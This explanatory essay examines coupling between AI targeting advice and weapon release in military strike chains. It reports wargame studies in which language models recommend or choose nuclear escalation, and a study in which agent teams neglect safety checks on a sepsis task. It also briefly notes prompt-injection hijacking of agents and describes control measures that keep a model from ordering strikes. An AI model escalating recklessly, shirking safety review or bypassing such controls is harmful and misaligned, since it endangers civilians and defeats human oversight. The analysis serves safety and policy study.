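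The people who make this case ask for different things. Scharre wants militaries to weigh the risk of autonomous weapons against their usefulness, and prefers teams of humans and machines whenever possible. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting, and operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. They also want purchasing standards, better training, and more testing, including under time pressure. Careful review at every stage takes time, so they are in effect asking for slack, though they don't propose a minimum wait. Such review would be hard to reconcile with the Army's hope of 1,000 decisions an hour unless the Army added many more reviewers.

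### Language models in simulated crises

Wargames provide striking evidence that models can recommend dangerous actions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

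At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. A side reached full strategic nuclear war three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, the model had chosen something less extreme, and a random accident built into the simulation raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

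GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it restrained. Targeting often involves deadlines. If a prompt includes the deadline, time pressure might make the advice itself worse, as well as leaving people less time to check it.

Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. His sample of 21 games was also small. Under his rules, the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Aggression could therefore help a model win, so the 95 per cent figure is a poor guide to how models would behave under other rules.

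Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the advisory role in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis, and asked eight models to recommend an action for a named country. They varied the country and some of the wording, and gave every prompt to every model five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time.

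The disagreement between runs matters more for testing. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A tester who asks once may therefore see a different recommendation from the one a commander later gets. Jensen and colleagues introduced some of this variation themselves by using a setting that leaves randomness in the answers and by shuffling the options each time. Consistency also does not make a model safe, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and recommended nuclear use most often.

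Even the language used can change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 chose to launch in 53 per cent of English runs, 13 per cent of Japanese runs and all French and Portuguese runs, so testing only in English would have understated the risk. Telling Sonnet to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

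Five of the models launched in most runs, whatever the language. The launch rates are weak evidence about real advice, because Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, made launching the surest way to win and did not mention civilians. The large swings in those rates are better evidence, because they came from changes that a military tester might never think to try.

Newer models are sensitive to framing too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more often when a prompt primed them for coercion. But the study counts harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, along with military posturing, so the result is not evidence that the models would readily use force.

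These studies follow earlier work on models that are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, and better reasoning did not remove it.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) offers a hopeful reply, based on a simpler version of the 2024 experiment with one small model from the French company Mistral. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls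 to restrict language models in national security are premature.

The argument is a good one, since some alarming results may reflect careless settings that a competent user would change. But the evidence comes from only ten simulations per setting, with one model and one starting scenario, and even the improved versions escalated somewhat. The proposed remedy also requires the user to know which tendency needs correcting. Milder recommendations are not always better, and a prompt about de-escalation will not stop a model from misidentifying a bus as a launcher.

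None of these experiments measures what happens when a model is only an adviser. In Payne's games, a model's choice took effect with nobody to reject it. Jensen and colleagues asked for recommendations, but no officer read them, so the results can't show whether bad advice would have changed a decision. Their study also has no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another just as often. The fixed list of options may also have distorted the results. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation responses.

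A business experiment gives some reason to think that an advisory role can produce restraint. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model advised on a vice-president's investment plans. In 500 cases where earlier results had been bad and the vice-president wanted to invest more anyway, the model never supported the plan. Investment decisions are very different from war, but the result makes it risky to assume that a model which escalates when it plays a president will also escalate when it advises one.

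The wargames therefore support the idea that limited testing can miss large changes in a model's behaviour. They don't show how often Maven's models give bad advice. They also concern national strategy, whereas most of Maven's work is more like deciding whether a truck is a launcher.

### Could two automated forces escalate together?

AI systems advising opposing sides might together escalate a conflict into a wider war, even if each system's advice looks sensible on its own. CERL's *Preventing a flash war* compares this risk to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. A large sale of futures contracts set off trading programs, which amplified the fall by rapidly buying and selling among themselves. Some human investors made the fall worse by selling too. By CERL's figures, the Dow Jones index dropped more than 9 per cent in five minutes and the market lost about $1 trillion.

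In the military version, one side's system detects enemy troops moving and recommends putting its forces on alert. The other side's system reads the alert as preparation for an attack and recommends moving missiles forward. Each recommendation seems reasonable on its own, and commanders with only minutes to respond may accept it without checking. CERL argues that a system built to maximise the chance of winning could recommend escalation at each step, much as a trader may be right to sell in a falling market even though everyone loses when all traders sell.

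Payne's games give this idea some support. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games, and an opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack. But the result depended heavily on the models playing. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling.

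The comparison with the stock market fails in several ways, two of which make the military case more dangerous. CERL points out that an exchange can halt trading for everyone, whereas nobody has the authority to halt two armies. Deaths from a strike are also permanent, while share prices can recover.

Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. The trading programs placed their own orders, while an advisory model needs a person to act on its output. Moving aircraft and troops also takes far longer than placing a sell order, which gives leaders time to talk to each other. CERL replies that people under pressure may defer to the machine. That could happen, but a commander who defers still takes longer to act than a trading program. The comparison therefore works best when both sides have defences that respond automatically, and less well for a system like Maven that presents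 a ranked list to its user.

CERL proposes an international treaty that would make military AI systems pause offensive action when fighting escalates too fast. It concedes that an aggressor might exploit the pause and defenders might suffer tactical defeats as a result.

### Slack delays correct action too

That concession applies to slack in general. A pause holds up every correct recommendation along with the wrong ones, and inaction can kill people, as it did at Dhahran. To justify a pause, its defender has to show that it prevents more harm than it causes:

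*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *m* × *V*

Here *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the chance that the pause lets someone catch a wrong one, and *H* is the harm a wrong strike does. The chance that the pause lets a real target escape is *m*, and the value of hitting that target is *V*.

Suppose a model recommends 100 strikes on missile launchers and five of the targets are really buses. A ten-minute pause lets staff catch two of the five, but ten of the 95 real launchers drive off. The pause is worthwhile only if hitting two buses would be worse than whatever those ten launchers go on to do. If the targets are bunkers, none will drive off, and a pause that catches even one mistake is probably worthwhile. Against incoming missiles, almost any pause is too long. A single rule for all targets would therefore be a mistake, and anyone defending separation has to justify it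 for each kind of target.

The experiments on language models are mostly evidence about *p*, and the Air Force's DASH trials give some error rates for planning tools. Neither provides a value for *c*, which matters just as much. If staff spend the extra ten minutes looking at the same wrong label on the same screen, *c* may be close to zero and the pause has only drawbacks. A military could estimate *c* in an exercise by planting wrong recommendations among correct ones and giving some teams one minute for each and others ten. It would then count the errors each group catches and the targets it loses.

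## The case that built-in separations give false assurance

Some people accept that a close link between AI advice and weapons is dangerous, but doubt that added safeguards make it much safer. They think *c* in the last calculation, the chance that a pause lets someone catch a wrong recommendation, is usually lower than designers suppose. They also think a safeguard can do harm, because people who trust it take more risks. Most of them wrote about reactors, bombers and fighter aircraft, so not every argument applies to a strike chain.

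### Perrow's two reasons

Perrow's first reason is that a safety device adds another part, which can affect the others in ways nobody planned. Dulac and colleagues retell one of his cases, the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Its builders installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

A validator could cause similar trouble. Suppose it rejects any message about a target not on the approved list. An officer learns that a building is a school and deletes it from the list, then sends a message cancelling the strike already under way. The validator rejects the cancellation because the school is no longer on the list.

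Second, Perrow thought that an organisation could not both let its staff improvise and hold them to orders drilled in advance. In a complex system, the people closest to a fault need the freedom to investigate and improvise, since nobody at headquarters could have foreseen it. A tightly coupled system needs drilled orders because there is no time to investigate, and one person's improvised fix can upset everything else. An analyst who sees a bus where the model detects a launcher should be free to stop and investigate, but a headquarters that wants 1,000 decisions an hour needs analysts to keep to the procedure.

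Researchers who study organisations with good safety records disagree. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises their advice, which includes having several independent channels for communication and decisions, and giving authority to the people closest to a danger. Their favourite example is the aircraft carrier, which has a strict chain of command but lets even the lowest-ranking sailor abort a landing.

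Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the carrier is a special case. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that the sailor can only call off a landing, which is almost always safe there. It is less safe at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A rule that anyone may stop a strike would therefore avoid Perrow's dilemma when the target is a bunker, which can be struck later, but not when it is an incoming missile, because stopping the interception is not safe.

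### How a backup can backfire

Redundancy means having several parts or people able to do the same job, so that one can cover for another. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, studied it in *The Limits of Safety*, his 1993 book on near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three ways this could happen:

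- One fault defeats several safeguards at once because they share something, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Among guards, the shared fault might be a traitor who knows everyone's routine.
- People check less carefully because they expect someone else to check.
- Managers run greater risks because they believe the safeguards will protect them.

*The Limits of Safety* describes a failure of warning lines that were supposed to be independent. The US Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, feared that it could not tell a broken cable from a Soviet attack on the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby to report by radio. On 24 November 1961, its headquarters lost contact with all three of its early-warning sites at once because the lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The crew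 of a B-52 near Thule confirmed that nobody had attacked the base.

In January 1968 a B-52 on the same duty caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan argues that a nuclear explosion there could have destroyed the radar, severed the cables and ended contact with the bomber at the same moment, which is what headquarters would have expected in a Soviet attack. Wentworth, citing the memories of a late friend who worked at Thule, says the aircraft narrowly missed the building that the base's bomb alarm cables ran through.

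The designers had counted the bomber only as protection against a false alarm, when it was also a possible cause of one. This doesn't show that the bomber was a bad idea, since it did its job in 1961 and the worst outcome in 1968 did not happen. Leveson and colleagues say that Sagan's near-misses in general can be read as proof of either luck or good defences.

The third danger, riskier operation, contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, and managers decided to launch in cold weather partly because they thought the second seal would hold even if the first failed. But the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. A commander who expects a validator to catch mistakes might similarly approve targets he would otherwise have questioned.

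In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system in which managers added guards, and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real guards or targeting staff behave this way.

### What a shared fault does to the numbers

An invented example shows how much it matters whether a model's errors and its checker's errors share a cause. The model makes 100,000 recommendations, of which 1 per cent, or 1,000, are wrong. The checker misses 5 per cent of errors. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the model's, 50 errors get through, or 0.05 per cent of all recommendations.

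Now suppose that half of the model's errors also deceive the checker, perhaps because both rely on the same blurred image. All 500 of those get through, along with 5 per cent of the other 500, which is 25. The total is 525, or 0.525 per cent, about ten times as many as before. In general, the share of recommendations that are wrong and get through is

*p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

where *p* is the model's error rate, *s* is the share of its errors that also deceive the checker, and *m* is the checker's miss rate on the rest. Even a small *s* matters. If only 5 per cent of the errors deceive both, the number that get through still almost doubles, from 50 to about 98.

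Adding a second checker, who also misses 5 per cent, helps far less than one might expect:

| Errors that get through, per 100,000 recommendations | One checker | Two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 50 | 2 or 3 |
| Half the errors deceive every checker | 525 | 501 |

A military could also test the checker on the wrong errors. If the organisers of an exercise plant only ordinary errors, they will find that the checker misses 5 per cent of errors, when the true figure in this example is 52.5 per cent. To get a useful estimate, they would have to plant decoys and mislabelled images that look convincing to both the model and the staff.

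Safeguards can share a fault even when the equipment is separate. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight out of Miami. The engines were independent, but the mechanics had left the sealing rings off the oil plugs in each one. In a strike chain, an analyst and a model may both depend on one drone's video or one out-of-date map. A checker with a different source, such as radar or someone who knows the bus route, would reduce *s*, though finding that source takes time. Even then, an analyst who sees the model's label first may not judge the second source independently.

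### AI agents that leave the checking to others

AI agents can neglect a problem that seems to be someone else's. This is a risk for militaries, which may be tempted to have agents check one another because agents are fast and don't get tired. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and the comparison was repeated on five of Anthropic's Claude models.

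In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the two weakest.

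The teams ran the finished software on real data less often than single agents, and so noticed fewer of the missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. This is good evidence that agents were leaving the overall result to others, though the experimenters observed these behaviours rather than controlling them. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same differences accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, and the effect was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, so a good result on one task did not predict a good result on another.

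Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought most teams close to the single agents' results, although one model still fell 8 points short on the news task.

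Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks on which Shen, Zhu and colleagues had already found a gap (*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, 2026), so the results don't show how common such gaps are. The agents were also writing software, not reviewing targets. Still, the study is a reason to add a fifth reviewer only after giving one checker the authority to stop a strike. But a safety lead that ran on the same model as the agents it was checking would not solve the problem of shared errors.

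### Practical drift and the 1994 shootdown

A safeguard can also weaken in daily use while the written rule stays the same. Scott Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel, called this practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He developed the idea in *Friendly Fire*, a book about the accident on 14 April 1994 in which two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard.

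On paper, the operation had ample separation between seeing an aircraft and shooting at it. Commanders had written the rules of engagement to slow any confrontation. Fighters had to search the no-fly zone before other allied aircraft entered. Controllers in a radar plane tracked everyone, and an officer aboard it, the airborne command element, had authority to stop an attack.

Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, trace how these safeguards had loosened. The helicopters flew to a town just inside the zone so often that they were officially exempt from the search rule, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The controllers had stopped handing helicopters over to the colleague responsible for the zone, probably because the helicopters usually stayed near its edge and two handovers seemed not worth the effort. Briefings had simplified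 the rules of engagement. These changes seemed safe until the helicopters flew deep into the zone.

The fighter pilots tried to identify the helicopters electronically and failed. Each then made a single pass, probably too fast and too far away to see the markings. The lead pilot thought the helicopters were Iraqi and asked his wingman to confirm it. The wingman answered "tally two", and later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as agreement and attacked without consulting the command element.

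The pilots had time to ask. Slow helicopters were little threat to an F-15, and officials told GAO, Congress's audit office, that they saw no reason for urgency (*Operation Provide Comfort*, 1997). About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off another interception. The director of operations had reminded fighter pilots to report to the command element, but the reminder evidently wasn't enough.

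Drift is only part of the explanation. The investigations identified more than 130 mistakes, according to an official familiar with them, and the people who spoke to GAO blamed poor discipline among the F-15 pilots. Consulting the command element might not have saved the helicopters, because hardly anyone on the radar plane knew where they were, but it would have given someone a chance to ask whether the helicopters could be friendly.

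Someone had approved the exemption from the search rule, so it was not drift. It was dangerous because the fighter pilots still relied on the rule and assumed that no friendly helicopters could be there. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements for the sake of speed, could create the same problem. If it waived a ten-minute hold for one unit, officers elsewhere might keep sending that unit doubtful targets, expecting someone to catch the mistakes during the hold.

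Waivers can also become routine. Dulac and colleagues report that the space shuttle programme had more than 3,000 waivers at any time. They put the number of components whose failure could destroy the vehicle at just over 4,000, including some that would do so only if a backup also failed. They add that NASA could not have flown if it had waited to resolve every uncertainty. But an official waiver, unlike drift, leaves a record, so the department could notify everyone who depends on the old rule.

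### The safety engineers' reply

Leveson agrees that redundancy adds complexity, encourages risk-taking and gives no protection against a bad design, but she objects that Perrow treated it as the only remedy. She and her colleagues call redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They would rather remove a hazard or make it less likely, which can also simplify the system. For example, connectors that fit together in only one way prevent wiring errors without an inspector.

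Perrow's critics also dispute the chart in which he sorted industries by complexity and coupling. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he placed relatively low, has a long record of deaths. The lack of an accidental detonation is weak evidence, given how close the bomber came to Thule. But Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some systems' coupling from how often they had accidents, which would make the chart useless for predicting accidents.

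Leveson and colleagues treat coupling as a feature of a particular design rather than of an industry, and one that engineers choose for a purpose. Engineers can therefore ask which hazard a link creates and whether the system needs that link to do its job. In a strike chain, one hazard is that software matches a mislabelled bus with a weapon. A designer could require a second type of sensor to confirm every vehicle before the matching step. The designer doesn't need to know in advance why the model might mislabel a bus, just as a ship's designer can provide lifeboats without predicting what will sink the ship.

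This answers Perrow's claim that accidents in such systems are inevitable better than it answers Sagan. The second sensor is still a check, and a good decoy might trigger a false reading from it too. The method also depends on someone identifying the hazard. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its parts worked as specified, because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines. The designers had not considered that interaction, and an AI model adds many more to consider.

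War makes the engineers' task even harder. Researchers studied the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Leveson and colleagues note that in wartime, speed may take priority over the crew's safety. The same pressure would weaken a hold or a second review in a targeting cell.

To counter drift, Leveson, Allen and Storey propose monitoring what people actually do and checking that local shortcuts stay within safe limits. For a strike chain, that could mean recording how long staff spend on each review and how often they reject a target. If a review meant to take ten minutes takes 40 seconds on busy nights, the commander needs to know that before relying on it.

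## Keeping advice apart from release authority

The most direct way to loosen the strike chain is to prevent an advisory model from ordering a strike. American commanders already keep the final approval for themselves. But a Maven user can go from a ranked list of aircraft to a strike order in one interface, so the barrier between advice and action is mostly a rule about who may give the order. Engineers can add a technical barrier by giving neither the model nor any program it controls the means to order a strike.

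### How the separation works

Suppose a model proposes a strike on a truck that may be a missile launcher. The model's software runs under its own account, which can only read sensor data and write proposals. The officer with release authority uses a different system and a different credential, such as a smart card with a PIN, which the model's software never handles. Separate accounts matter especially for AI agents, because an agent working through an officer's login can do anything the officer can.

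An agent acts through tools, which are functions developers connect to it, such as searching a database or sending a message. The designer leaves out any tool for weapon release and also has to look for tools that could have the same effect indirectly. If an agent can run any code it writes on a computer that reaches the effector network, it effectively has a release tool.

The officer reviews and approves the proposal on a separate device, outside the model's software. The device attaches a digital signature, a code that can only be produced with a secret key that stays on the officer's card. Software on the weapon's side checks the signature and ignores any order without a valid one. If the model's own platform did the checking, a fault there could let an unsigned order through.

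The signature should cover one exact proposal. The device computes a short digital fingerprint of the target, its coordinates, the weapon, a time limit and a serial number, and signs the fingerprint. If anyone later changes one digit of the coordinates, the fingerprint no longer matches and the weapon's software rejects the order. The time limit prevents an expired approval from taking effect, and the serial number prevents anyone from using the same approval twice.

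If the model's software controls the officer's screen, the officer could read the coordinates of a truck while signing those of a school, so the signing device itself has to display what it signs. Moving targets are another problem, because an approval tied to exact coordinates is useless once the truck drives off. A designer could instead tie the approval to the sensor's track of the truck within a set area, but the approval would then cover a bus if the sensor lost the truck at a junction and started tracking the bus instead.

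These measures protect against a model that malfunctions or has been hijacked. An enemy might hijack a model by hiding instructions in a document it reads (prompt injection). *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attacks on groups of communicating agents succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time when the agents lacked adequate safeguards. A hijacked model can still write a false proposal, but it cannot approve one without the officer's key.

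The protection also depends on habits. An officer who leaves the card in the reader all night reconnects the model to the weapon, as does a unit that sets the device to sign automatically during busy periods.

### Two designs on paper

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose six software layers, with the model confined to one of them. The last column of the table below applies each layer to the truck.

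| Layer | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input and provenance | Record where data came from and how reliable it is | Mark the drone video as four minutes old |
| Analytical model | Produce summaries and options | Label the truck a launcher |
| Orchestration | Choose models and backups, apply confidence limits | Send a doubtful label to a second model |
| Constraint and review | Apply the military's own rules, call in reviewers | Flag a school next to the truck |
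| Authorisation | Block action until a designated person or institution approves | Wait for the officer's signature |
| Audit and rollback | Log the model version, prompts, human interventions and results | Record who approved the strike |

Their central rule is that model output "cannot directly trigger kinetic, coercive, or strategically consequential action". They also want staff to be able to reject an output without breaking the workflow, and they want the system to send ambiguous or high-stakes cases to more senior reviewers.

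Wei and Shu wrote after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and they mainly wanted to stop a company from controlling what a military can do by changing or withdrawing its model. The same layers would also help against wrong advice, but they leave some gaps. If a model confidently labels a bus as a launcher, the system has no ambiguity to escalate. "Institutional approval" could also mean a standing permission for a whole class of targets, with no person looking at each one.

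Wei and Shu's design is conceptual, and they ran no experiment on it. They also withhold its internal methods as trade secrets, so nobody else can test their version. Braga and colleagues' design for the Brazilian armed forces is also conceptual, but more specific about permissions. Each agent gets only the tools its role needs, and a human must approve any recommendation that would affect a weapon. At the tactical level, agents may only raise alerts and make suggestions.

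### Nuclear precedents

Nuclear forces have separated these powers for decades. Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle a nuclear weapon or carry out a launch alone. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at almost the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A Permissive Action Link is a coded lock built into the weapon. The code comes from higher authority, so a crew or a thief with the weapon cannot arm it without that code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962.

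A signed approval resembles the coded lock because both keep the weapon from working until authorization is supplied from outside. The lock offers little protection if its code is poorly controlled. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that commanders had kept the missiles' launch codes set to eight zeros for years so that nothing would slow a launch, which the Air Force has denied.

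Nuclear procedures also differ from targeting in what people have to check. Launch officers confirm that an order is genuine and leave it to the president to judge whether it is wise. An officer approving a strike on a truck has to judge whether the proposed strike is wise, which keys and codes can't help with, and may have to do so dozens of times in a shift.

### The rules in December 2026

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. The directive permits such a weapon if three senior officials approve it before development and three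 approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary can waive those reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The directive mostly does not restrict advisory models. It applies only to weapon systems, which on a narrow reading do not include software that only proposes targets. If the software counts as part of a weapon, the weapon is probably "semi-autonomous", meaning that it attacks only targets an operator has selected, and so needs no senior review. Software in such a weapon may find targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator controls the decision to select each target. The directive does not specify how much the operator must know for that decision to count.

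CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would probably bring parts of Maven under the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to finish it and required a review of the text every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and no revised text seems to be public. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and for "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A military could meet that definition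 by correcting mistakes after a strike, without requiring approval beforehand.

The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance attached to it. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Congress may replace some of this with law. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote rules on military AI into its version of the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year and approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, as reported in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the systems the rules cover would need:

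- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the system
- a way to intervene or terminate an action
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The committee would also write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses. Much of the text follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and it includes large parts of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly co-wrote. None of the listed rules requires separate credentials or signed approvals, so a military could meet them with an approval button on the model's own screen.

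The committee would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. A president could therefore make the decision personally while relying on an AI-generated target list or attack warning.

The bill was not yet law at the start of December, so the Senate's rules on human control could still change or be dropped. The committee had reported its text to the full Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could compare it only with the Senate committee's text. The House version separately orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. As of 3 December, lawmakers were still considering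 additions, including stricter controls on chip exports, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

### Has the model already decided?

Critics of approval steps argue that an officer's authority means little if a model has already chosen what the officer sees. Suppose a model examines 40 vehicles, discards 37 and presents three as launchers, each with two aircraft that could bomb it. The officer can refuse all three, but she isn't shown the 37 discarded vehicles, the camera angle that shows a row of bus windows, or the option of watching for another hour. People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias.

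Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, a series for the National Defense University, divide military AI into five levels of autonomy and put advisory AI at the second. At that level a person still has the main authority, but the way the software frames the options influences them before they start deliberating. They add that AI removes the friction that used to force people to pause and reflect. They say that early intelligence systems have already narrowed the choices people see before any review begins, but they cite no study or case.

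Witnesses similarly warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Annett and Giordano's remedy is Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that a request for approval at the end of the process comes too late, while approval of every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They would instead build the commander's intentions into the software from the beginning. Their model is, in effect,

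*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*)

where *f* is how often a part of the system's behaviour changes. *A* is what the AI would do if left alone, *W* is the weight that commanders give to each part, and *S* is what the system actually does. It works rather like the equaliser on a stereo, which turns the bass up and the treble down. Lasting aims and policies are the slow parts, and the weights preserve them. Quick reactions to events are the fast parts, and commanders can turn those up or down as conditions change.

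The proposal has an advantage over a last-minute approval, because a constraint set at the beginning also affects which vehicles the model discards. But Annett and Giordano don't explain how to measure the frequency of a targeting decision, and they report no test. Firing a missile is also a yes-or-no act, so a weight of 0.3 on it has no obvious meaning. A commander who writes constraints in advance can forbid strikes near schools but cannot foresee that one school is missing from the map. Someone looking at the site just before the strike might notice the school's playground.

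Their two articles also differ on human approval. In April they wanted mandatory human checkpoints at defined thresholds, along with transparent outputs and decision logs. In May they put more weight on control through design and argued against halting an automated process for human input. The April position is better for a strike chain, because a military can set constraints early and still require a person to approve the strike.

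### How to make approval mean more

Defenders of separate release authority can accept much of the criticism. Wei and Shu themselves write that a human can be nominally in the loop while a supplier decides which options are available. The answer is to change what the approver can see and do.

The most useful change is to give the approving officer a source that the model did not use, which reduces the risk that one faulty source misleads both. Braga and colleagues want every recommendation to come with a chain of evidence leading back to its sources. That would help the officer spot an invented fact, but it would not be an independent check, because all the evidence could come from a single drone video. It would also help if the officer had to record what she thinks a vehicle is before seeing the model's label.

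The system could also show rejected options. The officer would see some of the 37 discarded vehicles, the reasons for discarding them, and an option to keep watching that is always available. But with hundreds of options per problem, as in the Air Force's second sprint, software would have to choose which rejected ones to show. A random sample would at least prevent the model from choosing them. If a language model writes the reasons, it might invent them.

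The approver must also be able to refuse without stopping everyone else's work. If approval takes one click but refusal freezes the queue and requires a written explanation to a colonel, a tired officer will approve doubtful targets. Under Wei and Shu's rule on rejection, a refused proposal to strike a truck could go back to the analysts while the next proposal comes up. Commanders would also have to avoid ranking officers by how many strikes they approve.

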